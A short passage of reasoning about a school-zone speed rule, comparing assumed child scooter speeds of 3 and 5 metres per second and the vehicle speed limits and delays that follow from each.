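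The drafter could keep assuming that children move at 3 metres per second and accept that the rule does not fully protect those on scooters, or assume 5 metres per second everywhere, which lowers the permitted vehicle speed to 10 mph with 1.5 metres of room and 16 mph with three. The choice depends on how many children ride scooters to that school, which someone could find out by counting them at the gate for a week. Until then, the lower vehicle speed is the better choice, since with 1.5 metres of room it adds only another 12 seconds per 200 metres.
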